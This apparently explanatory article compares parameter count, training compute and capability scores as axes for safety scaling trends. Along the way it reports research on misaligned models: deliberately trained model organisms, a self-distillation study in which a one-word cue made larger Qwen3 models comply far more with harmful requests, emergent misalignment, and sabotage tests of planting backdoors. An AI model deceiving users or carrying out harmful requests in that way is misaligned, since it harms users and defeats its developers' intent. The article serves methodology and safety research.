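# Parameter count, training compute or capability score: choosing the axis for safety scaling trends

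## Scale sweeps and the three ways to measure scale

A language model is misaligned to the extent that it acts against the goals its developers intended, for example by deceiving its users or by helping with a request it should refuse. AI safety researchers want to know whether such behaviour becomes more or less common as models grow. They usually run the same test on several models of different sizes and plot misalignment against scale. They have measured scale in at least three ways: by the number of parameters in a model (the weights that training adjusts), by the amount of computation used to train it, and by a score for its general ability. The same test results can give a different curve for each measure.

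A misalignment measure quantifies how often or how strongly a model behaves against its intended goals, or how strongly an internal mechanism for doing so is present. A simple example is the compliance rate on SORRY-Bench, which is the share of its 440 unsafe requests that a model carries out instead of refusing. Most such measures are meant to capture a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write a phishing email but decline to do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) supports the distinction with experiments on four propensities, including risk aversion, in which systems with similar capabilities performed differently in predictable ways because their tendencies differed. However, a single number rarely isolates a propensity.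 A model that cannot write working code cannot plant a working backdoor either, so it will score as safe on a sabotage test.

Researchers often deliberately train a model to show a misaligned behaviour so that they can study it, and they call such a model a model organism. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) traces the term to biology, where researchers use a controlled stand-in such as the fruit fly in place of organisms that are harder to experiment on. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed doing the same for AI in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a post that also recruited for the AI developer Anthropic. They ranked demonstrations by realism. The weakest show only that a model can misbehave when someone trains or prompts it to, and the strongest show the behaviour appearing even though the training was designed to prevent it.

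An organism also has to resemble the models it stands for. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked 80 released organisms built on a two-billion-parameter model. The organisms' chat quality had dropped to 85.7% of the original model's, and a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked had dropped to 46.7%. Such damage lowers general ability without changing the parameter count, so an organism may belong at a different place on a capability axis from the model it was made from.

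A scale sweep repeats the same measurement on models of increasing size, preferably from one family, meaning that one developer trained them in the same generation with a similar recipe. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a sweep of six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was trained to reproduce, without a cue in its prompt, the output it would have given with the cue. The updated model then became the teacher for the next round. The cue was the word "Excellent", and the training prompts were 20 harmful requests that every model initially refused or answered safely. Smaller models complied with harmful requests more often before this training, so the paper plots the change from each model's starting point. The change increased with every step up in size. The smallest model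 ended up complying less than before, while the largest model's compliance rose by 64 points on the SORRY-Bench benchmark and 65 on StrongREJECT.

Scale sweeps differ in how closely their models share a recipe. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks for at least five sizes spread over a hundredfold range, all trained with the same data and procedure, since otherwise nobody can separate the effect of size from that of the recipe. The Pythia family meets this standard, with 16 models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the same data in the same order. The widely used Qwen2.5 family covers the required sizes, but its models also differ in architecture and pretraining settings.

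### Why researchers want a trend

Few safety researchers can run controlled training experiments on the largest models, and even developers prefer to experiment on small ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, note that experiments, not the final training run, account for most of the cost of developing a model. Researchers can instead measure a trend across small models and extend it to sizes that nobody has tested or built. Hubinger and colleagues covered all three axes from the start, asking how success at catching alignment failures would scale with model size and training compute, and whether the techniques would keep working as AI systems became more capable.

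Extending a trend line beyond the data can be unreliable. The most regular trends in the field are scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error during training to its size and data, but even these are hard to detect in small models. Lourie and colleagues found no usable law when they tried only 4 or 16 training configurations at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also caution that extrapolating compounds small errors. Behaviour is less regular than prediction error, and they cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

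A further problem arises when a measure combines several kinds of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind occurs 10 times per thousand answers at every size, and another occurs 0.1 times per thousand for each billion parameters. The total is 10.1 at one billion parameters and 11 at ten billion, which looks nearly flat. A power law (a curve proportional to size raised to a fixed exponent) drawn through those two points predicts about 13 at one trillion parameters, but the true figure is 110. Canale proves more generally that when the total is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a single power law fitted to small models always predicts too little for larger ones.

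### Three candidate axes

Researchers plot misalignment against parameter count to learn what happens when a developer builds a larger model. Parameter counts are easy to get for openly released models, and they suit model families, which developers release as a series of sizes. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, uses parameter count for five model series and reports that the larger models score as safer on average in all of them. However, *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) leaves proprietary models out of its regressions on size because their developers do not publish the counts. For some architectures, researchers must also choose whether to count all the parameters or only those in use at a given moment.

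Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and it suits the question of what happens if a developer spends more. It depends on the amount of training text as well as on model size, so a developer can raise it by building a bigger model or by training the same one for longer, and the two methods produce different models. Canale therefore calls parameter count alone an ambiguous axis, citing the work on how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. For many models, the compute figure is an outsider's estimate.

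A capability score combines a model's results on many general benchmarks into one number. Using it as the axis shows what happens as models get better at tasks, however they improved. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) built such a score from twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score requires only a model's answers, so it can compare open models with models whose developers disclose little about them. It also captures improvements from better data or fine-tuning, which leave the parameter count unchanged. But the units mean little on their own. The paper's scores run from 4.85 for the strongest model listed to −7.56 for the weakest, and on that scale no model can be called "twice as capable" as another.

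The main difficulty is that these quantities tend to rise together within a family. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, for example, is bigger than its siblings and generally better at tasks, so a size sweep alone cannot show which of the two a behaviour follows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report their result as an effect of model size, but they explain it by ability, arguing that larger models make more use of information in their prompts, so the same one-word cue shifts their predictions further and gives the training a stronger signal to amplify. If that is right, a small model that uses its prompt unusually well should be just as vulnerable as a large one, and a large model that uses its prompt poorly should be less vulnerable. Their data include neither kind of model. The same confusion affects *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*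 (2025), which sets out to isolate the effect of capability by comparing models of different parameter counts within a family.

### Statistical terms

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters are evenly spaced. Sweeps cover such wide ranges that on an ordinary axis, four of the six Qwen3 models above would crowd into the leftmost quarter. If only the size axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that every doubling of size adds the same amount to the measure, say five percentage points. Capability scores like those of Ren and colleagues need an ordinary axis because they can be negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm.

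Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line, from −1 (a perfect fall) through 0 to 1 (a perfect rise). Spearman correlation (ρ) is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the models counts. Take four invented models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters that misbehave in 10, 20, 30 and 40% of tests. The Spearman correlation between size and misbehaviour is 1, while the Pearson correlation is 0.82 using the raw sizes and 1 using their logarithms. Taking logarithms of size can therefore change the Pearson correlation but not the Spearman correlation. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report r = 0.67 across 13 models between parameter count and emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task such as writing insecure code. Ren and colleagues use Spearman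 correlation to compare safety benchmarks with their capability score.

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that reflects how far chance could have moved it. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. If a model misbehaves on 30 of 100 prompts, the interval runs from roughly 21 to 39%, and with 300 of 1,000 it narrows to 27 to 33%. Trends have intervals too. Canale reanalysed public data on training Pythia text classifiers to resist attacks, and estimated that the compute needed to keep the attack success rate under 10% grows as scale to the power 0.60, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A tenfold increase in scale would then multiply the compute needed by about 4, and plausibly by anything from 2.6 to 6. More prompts give a more precise measurement of each model but don't add models, so a slope fitted to five models is still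 based on only five points.

A confounder is a third variable that affects both things being compared and so creates or distorts the link between them. For example, one developer might make only large models and train them hard to refuse, while another makes only small ones and does not. A plot of all their models would show larger models to be safer, even if size had no effect on safety. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), a study from outside safety research, notes that pooling families mixes up parameter count with differences in pretraining data, architecture and how the model splits up text. It therefore repeated the analysis within single families. That left six Qwen2.5 models, four of them below 10 billion parameters, and a correlation that depended heavily on the other two. Capability is harder to deal with than the developer's training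 recipe, because building a bigger model is one way of making it more capable, and size may affect safety through capability.

### Two models that change places

The following two models are invented and have the same capability score. One is older and large, and the other is newer, small and trained on far more text. The compute figures assume six operations per parameter for each token (word or piece of a word) of training text, the approximation Ren and colleagues use where no published figure exists.

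| Invented model | Parameters | Training text | Training compute | Capability score | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, large | 40 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.0 | 10% |
| Newer, small | 8 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.0 | 30% |

Against parameter count, the newer model is on the left and the older one on the right, and the line between them falls, so larger models look safer. Against training compute, the models change places because the newer, smaller one used three times as much. The line now rises, so more compute looks dangerous. Against the capability score, one point is directly above the other, so there is no trend. General ability therefore does not explain the gap of 20 percentage points, and a researcher would look for its cause in the data or the safety training.

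Real models can change order when the axis changes from parameter count to capability score. In Ren and colleagues' list, Llama-3 8B Instruct has a capability score of 1.10 and Falcon 40B Instruct 0.54, although the Llama model has a fifth of the parameters. Models of about equal capability can also differ in how safely they act. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, finds different safety scores among models with similar results on two standard knowledge tests. These differences partly correspond to which organisation built the model.

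## Parameter count and training compute: what each counts

Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but some models have two counts. A dense model uses every weight to process every token, so one number describes its size. A mixture-of-experts model keeps many of its weights in separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total count covers all the weights, and its active count covers only those used for a given token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, while its dense relative Qwen3.5-27B has 27 billion by either count. The first model is almost fifteen times the size of the second by total parameters, but more than a third smaller by active parameters.

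The better count depends on what a researcher wants to explain. For factual knowledge, the evidence favours total parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,311 factual questions, many of them very obscure, to 41 mixture-of-experts models. Total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in the models' scores and active parameters for 41%. Li attributes the difference to models storing facts across all their experts, including those that a given token never reaches. The gap may be smaller than these percentages suggest. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, checked the first version of the work and noted that most of the active counts lay between 10 and 40 billion. A narrow range makes any fit look worse. When Li used each count to predict the size of models left out of the fit, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for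 total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. These results concern stored knowledge, so the same count may not work best for studying deception or compliance with harmful requests.

Both counts include the embedding weights, a table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. Models in a family usually share a vocabulary, so the table is a larger share of the weights in the smaller models. With 150,000 tokens and 1,000 numbers for each, it holds 150 million weights, a quarter of a model with 600 million parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters might use 8,000 numbers per token, and its table of 1.2 billion weights would be less than 2% of the total. Some developers add a second table of the same size to turn the model's output back into tokens, while others reuse the first. Leaving embeddings out would hardly move the large models in a sweep, but it could shift the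 smallest ones noticeably to the left.

Two copies of a model can also have the same parameter count and behave differently. People often quantise a model, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits. The count stays the same, but the rounding changes the weights and can change the answers. Researchers who test a model through a commercial service may not know which copy they are getting. Li cites a study of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta released.

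Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. The small model has a low parameter count but gets some of its ability, and perhaps some of its habits, from the larger model. A parameter axis places it beside small models trained only on ordinary text. Outsiders can sometimes find traces of distillation. Models from different developers almost never give the same wrong answer to a question about a rare fact, but Li found that when Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and one of four models from other developers were both wrong, they gave the same answer 36 to 50% of the time. Li suspects that Baidu trained ERNIE 4.5 on a mixture of other models' outputs. Sturb and LawrenceC are more cautious, because developers' models differ in answering style and the scoring favoured some styles over others.

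### Estimating the size of closed models

The developers of the most capable models rarely publish parameter counts. Outsiders can estimate them from the price and speed of the service, but Li puts the uncertainty at more than a factor of two, because speed also depends on the provider's hardware and on how it groups users' requests. Several newer methods instead rely on how many facts a model has memorized. A model can calculate a sum without having stored the answer, but it has to store a fact such as the year an obscure museum opened, and this takes up weights. Published estimates of the capacity range from about 2 to 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

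Recall also rises with size in other tests. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests whether models can recall all the documented accounts of a disputed fact, reports an average complete recall of 5.48% for open models under 10 billion parameters and 52.38% for the best model above one trillion. Comparing an average with a single best model exaggerates the effect of size, but the gap is large.

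Li built a set of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty and later removed 89 that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer on file. Reference models of increasing size set the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if a 32-billion-parameter model answers it correctly and a 7-billion-parameter model does not. A model's score is its percentage of correct answers, averaged over the tiers. Li then plotted the scores of 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, against the logarithm of their size and fitted a straight line:

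score = 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores, and Li inverted it to estimate the size of closed models from their scores:

parameters = 10^((score − constant) / 15.9)

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. The 11.5-point difference is 0.72 of a tenfold step, or a factor of about 5.3 (10^0.72). Li therefore estimates 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5.

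Inverting the line also magnifies errors. One percentage point of score corresponds to about 16% in size, so an error of five points doubles or halves the estimate. Li tested the method by leaving out each open model and predicting its size from the others. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 86% were within a factor of three of the true size. But the method put a 109-billion-parameter Llama model at about 18 billion and a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model at about 490 billion. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which for GPT-5.5 gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Even this range may be too narrow, because Li had only two reference points above one trillion and had to extend the line beyond them.

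The estimates also depend on the scoring rules. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. It subtracted marks for wrong answers but, contrary to its own description, reset negative tier totals to zero. This helped small models, which guess more often, and flattened the fitted line, so the high scores of closed models corresponded to very large sizes. Sturb and LawrenceC removed the reset and 131 questions they judged ambiguous or wrong, which lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Li replied with estimates under ten combinations of scoring rule and reference models, ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The fit to open models does not settle which rule to use either. Sturb and LawrenceC found a milder penalty that fitted those models slightly better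 than the original rule but gave closed models sizes they thought were too small. The revised paper, which gives the figure of 4.7 trillion, drops the penalty.

Refusals create a more specific problem for safety research. Li's method treats "I don't know" as ignorance, so it underestimates the size of cautious models. Its estimates for Claude Opus without extended reasoning are 892 billion parameters for version 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals rather than to smaller models. If the training that makes a model cautious about facts also makes it refuse more harmful requests, a plot of harmful compliance against estimated size would place the cautious models on the left with low compliance, and larger models would look less safe even if size had no effect.

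*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's parameter count from how accurately it completes texts that almost every developer trains on, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible. Nikolić gave each model 123,000 prompts, each a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens from one of 37 such works, and asked for the next word. Principal component analysis then combined the hundreds of accuracy figures into one score, weighted to capture the largest differences between models. Nikolić fitted a curve from this score to the known sizes of 19 dense models. When each model was left out in turn, its predicted size was always within a factor of two of the true one. For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the method gave only a lower bound on total size, which ranged from 11 to 86% of the true figure.

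The two methods can disagree widely. Nikolić's curve puts GPT-4.1 at 122 billion parameters, with a lower bound of 111 billion. Li's estimate is 2.2 trillion, with an interval from 677 billion to 6.9 trillion. If Li's central figure were right, Nikolić's lower bound would be only 5% of the true size, a smaller share than for any of the 16 open models. At the bottom of Li's interval it would be 16%, within the range Nikolić observed. So the results are compatible if GPT-4.1 is a mixture-of-experts model with well under two trillion parameters, but OpenAI has not published its design.

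Ranking models by size may be easier than estimating their sizes. Nikolić also tested which of two models is larger, and about 90% of the positive verdicts were correct for dense open models. A Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models, so it could tolerate imprecise size estimates better than a fitted slope could. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, combining limited information from a model's output with the time the model takes to produce its first token. It estimated the parameter counts of open models above three billion parameters to within 53%.

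Parameter estimates based on recall have another weakness that better calibration would not fix. They convert a model's performance into a parameter count, using an intermediate score that Nikolić describes as an index of general capability. A researcher who uses these estimates to test whether misalignment follows size or ability is therefore partly comparing ability with itself. Disclosed parameter counts do not have this problem.

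### Training compute and its formula

During training, a model processes each token in two stages. It first predicts the next token, which takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training program then works backwards through the model to determine how each weight should change, which takes about four more. Adding these up gives the approximation behind the compute figures for the two invented models above:

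training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should use the number of active parameters, because the idle experts add no computation. Training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on a given text would therefore take roughly as much compute as training a dense model of 17 billion parameters on it.

If two dense models each train on 15 trillion tokens, the one with 8 billion parameters needs 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the one with 70 billion needs 6.3 × 10²⁴. The larger model has 8.75 times as many parameters and uses 8.75 times as much compute. On a logarithmic axis, switching from parameters to compute shifts every point sideways by the same distance, so the slope and correlation do not change. In such a family, compute adds no information beyond parameter count. The fully trained Pythia models, which all trained on the same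 data, are a real example.

The two axes give different pictures once the amount of text grows with model size. A well-known case is the compute-optimal rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 and illustrated with a model called Chinchilla. They asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and text so as to minimise prediction error. Their answer was to increase both in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing the number of tokens in the formula with 20 times the number of parameters gives

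training compute ≈ 120 × parameters²

A model ten times as large then needs a hundred times the compute. The table applies both recipes to the same two sizes.

| Training text | Compute, 8 billion parameters | Compute, 70 billion parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens for both | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.75 |
| 20 tokens per parameter (0.16 and 1.4 trillion) | 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 77 |

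Many developers deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Researchers call this overtraining. The 8-billion-parameter model in the first row was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the recommended amount. The same 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. Both models would be at the same point on a compute axis, although the second is almost ten times the size of the first and was trained on a tenth as much text.

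Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who forecast the abilities of AI agents, corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same prediction error under Hoffmann's laws, which they call scaled FLOP. This lowers the compute figure for overtrained models. When they predicted benchmark scores among 38 models, the typical error was about 15 percentage points using release date, 10 using scaled compute and 7 using a summary of the models' results on other benchmarks. Even scaled compute was thus a worse guide to ability than direct measurement. The correction also assumes that models with equal prediction error are equivalent. That may not hold for misbehaviour, which could depend on a model's training data as well as on how well it predicts text.

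### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Post-training comes next and includes teaching the model to follow instructions. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Reinforcement learning does not fit the formula well because the model generates much of its own training material, and generating an attempt takes compute even if the attempt is later discarded.

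For years, leaving out post-training compute hardly mattered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that until around September 2024 most language models used 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. That changed with the methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, though it warns that the figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer kind. The formula would place the second model ten times lower on the compute axis, even though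 the two perform equally well.

Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. No earlier GPT model had used less than the one before it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because it lacked the time, data and spare compute for experiments to do the same at GPT-4.5's scale. Epoch AI made this judgement from outside OpenAI and calls the exact numbers uncertain. It also expected compute to start rising again with the next generation. If this judgement is right, a safety trend plotted against training compute would place GPT-5 to the left of GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

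GPT-5 is not an isolated case. Epoch AI found that most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while compute for the largest training runs grew about fivefold each year. Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the larger models and did not clearly beat its best competitors.

The formula also omits the compute a model uses while answering. Many models can answer immediately or reason at length first, with the same weights and training compute. Li compared the two modes in 30 pairs. Reasoning improved factual recall in 18 of them. The average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 percentage points, but individual results ranged from a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Recall is a task where reasoning should help least, since it cannot supply a fact the model never stored. A safety study can therefore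 get two results from one model at the same training compute, and a sweep that mixes the modes adds scatter unrelated to training.

It is also hard to say where a model's training begins and ends. Epoch AI counts only the final run, although its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If experiments counted, GPT-5 would probably have a higher total than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also asks whether the total for a small model trained on text written by a large one should include the compute that trained the large one. Including it could multiply the distilled model's figure many times, while leaving it out makes the model look remarkably efficient.

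For closed models, outsiders using the formula have to estimate both parameters and tokens. If each estimate could be off by a factor of three, the result could be off by a factor of nine. Parameter estimates based on recall are a poor starting point, since for mixture-of-experts models they tend towards the total count, while the formula needs the active count. In Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the total is about 23 times the active count. Pimpale and colleagues switched from compute to release dates for their final forecasts, partly because developers no longer disclose training compute for most leading models.

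### Algorithmic progress

Even with exact compute figures for every model, including post-training, the same amount of compute would correspond to different levels of ability in different years, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and it includes better architectures and better data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated its speed. They first combined 38 benchmarks into one ability score for each of 179 models, and then assumed that

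ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain in ability per unit of ln(compute), and b is the quality of the training recipe. Within a family that shares a recipe, b stays constant, so the slope of ability against ln(compute) gives k. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. The researchers used that value to calculate b for every other model and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading ones. A rise of 0.297 in b keeps ability constant when ln(compute) falls by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, so the compute needed for a given ability fell roughly sixfold each year.

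Ho and colleagues emphasise that the uncertainty is very large, and most of it comes from k. The LLaMA 2 value of 0.20 gives a fourfold reduction per year, while the LLaMA 3.1 value of 0.12 gives a twentyfold reduction. With statistical error included, their range is 1 (no progress) to 50. They estimated each value of k from only four models, and all twelve models come from one developer. The method also assumes that recipes improve equally fast for small and large training runs, which they lacked the data to check. They excluded distilled models because, as Epoch AI also notes, the compute behind such a model is hard to define.

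This uncertainty affects any sweep that covers several years of models. At the central estimate, a model from 2025 is about as able as one from 2023 that used 36 times the compute, but the range for that factor runs from 1 to 2,500. A trend against compute across such a sweep mixes the effect of more compute with the effect of better training recipes, and nobody knows the second effect well enough to subtract it.

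Parameter counts have a similar problem, but only for some kinds of task. According to an earlier study that Li discusses, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. Li compared open models of the same size by release date and found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month, but recall of obscure facts did not improve measurably between 2023 and 2026. Sturb and LawrenceC tried several ways to overturn the recall result and failed, though they add that the earlier study never claimed to cover factual recall. So a recent 8-billion-parameter model may reason much better than an old one of the same size and know no more obscure facts. Sturb and LawrenceC also suspect that part of the apparent gain per parameter comes from developers using more and more compute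 to train small models. A parameter axis would show this as progress at a fixed size, while a compute axis would show the small models moving to the right.

### What each axis is good for

Parameter count suits someone who has to choose which open model to run. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines cannot change how the developer trained it and can only choose among the available sizes that its hardware can handle. The total parameter count and the number of bits per weight determine how much memory the model needs, and the active count largely determines how much computation each token takes. If the smaller models in a family comply with more harmful requests, a plot of compliance against parameter count shows how much safety the hospital would give up by choosing a smaller one. This comparison holds only within one family and generation. A newer model of the same size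 will have been trained with a different recipe and probably on more text, so the hospital would have to test it separately. Quantised copies also need their own tests, because they have the same parameter count as the original.

Training compute is a useful axis for developers because they can set it before a run, like the dose in a drug trial, and measure how misalignment changes as it increases. They can also vary it without changing the model's size by testing copies saved at different points during training. But extra compute doesn't always go toward the same thing. It can go toward a bigger model, more text or more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving goals and so could plausibly affect deception or rule-breaking in a way that extra text would not. A developer who wants a usable trend therefore has to record pretraining and post-training compute separately, along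 with the number of parameters and tokens, and change one of them at a time.

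## Capability scores: how they are built and where they fail

Parameter count and training compute describe what a developer put into a model, while a capability score describes how well the resulting model performs on tests. Such a score is hard to build because it combines many test results into one number. Researchers have to choose the tests, weight them and decide how to handle missing results, and each decision can change a model's position on the axis.

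### The first principal component

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models on their twelve benchmarks and put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They made a separate table for 27 base models, which were pretrained but not trained to converse.

They first standardised each column by subtracting the average result and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model, whatever the benchmark. Next, principal component analysis found the direction along which the models differ most. The direction is a list of twelve weights, one per benchmark, whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying a model's standardised results (z) by the weights (w) and adding up the products gives its capability score:

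score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

With only two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. A hypothetical model 1 standard deviation above average on the first benchmark and 0.4 above on the second would score 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.4 = 0.99. With twelve equally weighted benchmarks, each weight would be 0.29, and a model 1 standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score 3.46. The actual weights are not exactly equal, so Llama-3 70B Instruct's score of 4.58 corresponds only roughly to being 1.3 standard deviations above average on each benchmark.

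The first component accounts for 70.8% of the variation in results among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. These percentages mostly reflect how strongly the benchmarks correlate with one another. For the chat models, the average correlation between two benchmarks is 0.675. If every pair correlated at that level, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70%. So the percentage shows that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but not why they do.

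The table shows Llama-3 8B and Falcon 40B, whose order reverses when the axis changes, and a second pair from the paper's lists. The compute figures come from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024).

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining compute | Score, chat version | Score, base version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.10 | 0.43 |
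| Falcon 40B | 40 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.54 | −0.28 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 32 billion | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.93 | 1.91 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 72 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.76 | 2.14 |

Llama-3 8B is ahead of Falcon 40B on both scores and on compute, and behind only on parameter count. The larger Qwen model is ahead of the smaller one on parameters, compute and the base score, but behind on the chat score. The two models may have responded differently to chat training, or the reversal may be noise, since the 0.17 gap in chat score is only about 0.05 standard deviations per benchmark. The gap between the Llama and Falcon chat models is also only about 0.16.

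Each model's score also depends on which other models are in the table. Adding a strong model changes every column's average and spread, and therefore every other model's score. To include OpenAI's GPT-4o, Ren and colleagues had to drop two benchmarks and recalculate every model's score. The base and chat lists are calculated separately, so a 1.0 in one does not equal a 1.0 in the other. Scores from different papers also do not belong on the same axis.

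### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a complete table, or a way of filling the gaps. Over several years of AI development the gaps become very large, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once new models ace them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses a method that works with incomplete results. Ho and colleagues, who describe it, assume that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the model's ability and on the benchmark's difficulty and slope:

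expected result = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. If ability equals difficulty, the expected result is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected result rises as ability increases past that point. A program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the expected results match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 results, about a fifth of a complete table of every model on every benchmark. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on the benchmarks of both.

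The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the researchers had to fix a zero point. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4o has an ability of 1.77, which implies a WinoGrande result of 85%. Ren and colleagues measured 84.5%.

The published index uses the same method but rescales the scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) give 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting score differences as multiples of a familiar one, such as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra is above GPT-5 by about 0.7 times that gap.

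Ho and colleagues also compared their ability scores with a measure their method does not use, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. The science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. This supports combining benchmarks, although task length is itself a measure of ability and does not measure misbehaviour.

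### Observational scaling laws

Both of these scores reduce a model to one number, whereas Ruan and colleagues used three. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which covered programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability as well as knowledge and reasoning. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. A model's scores on the three components form its capability vector.

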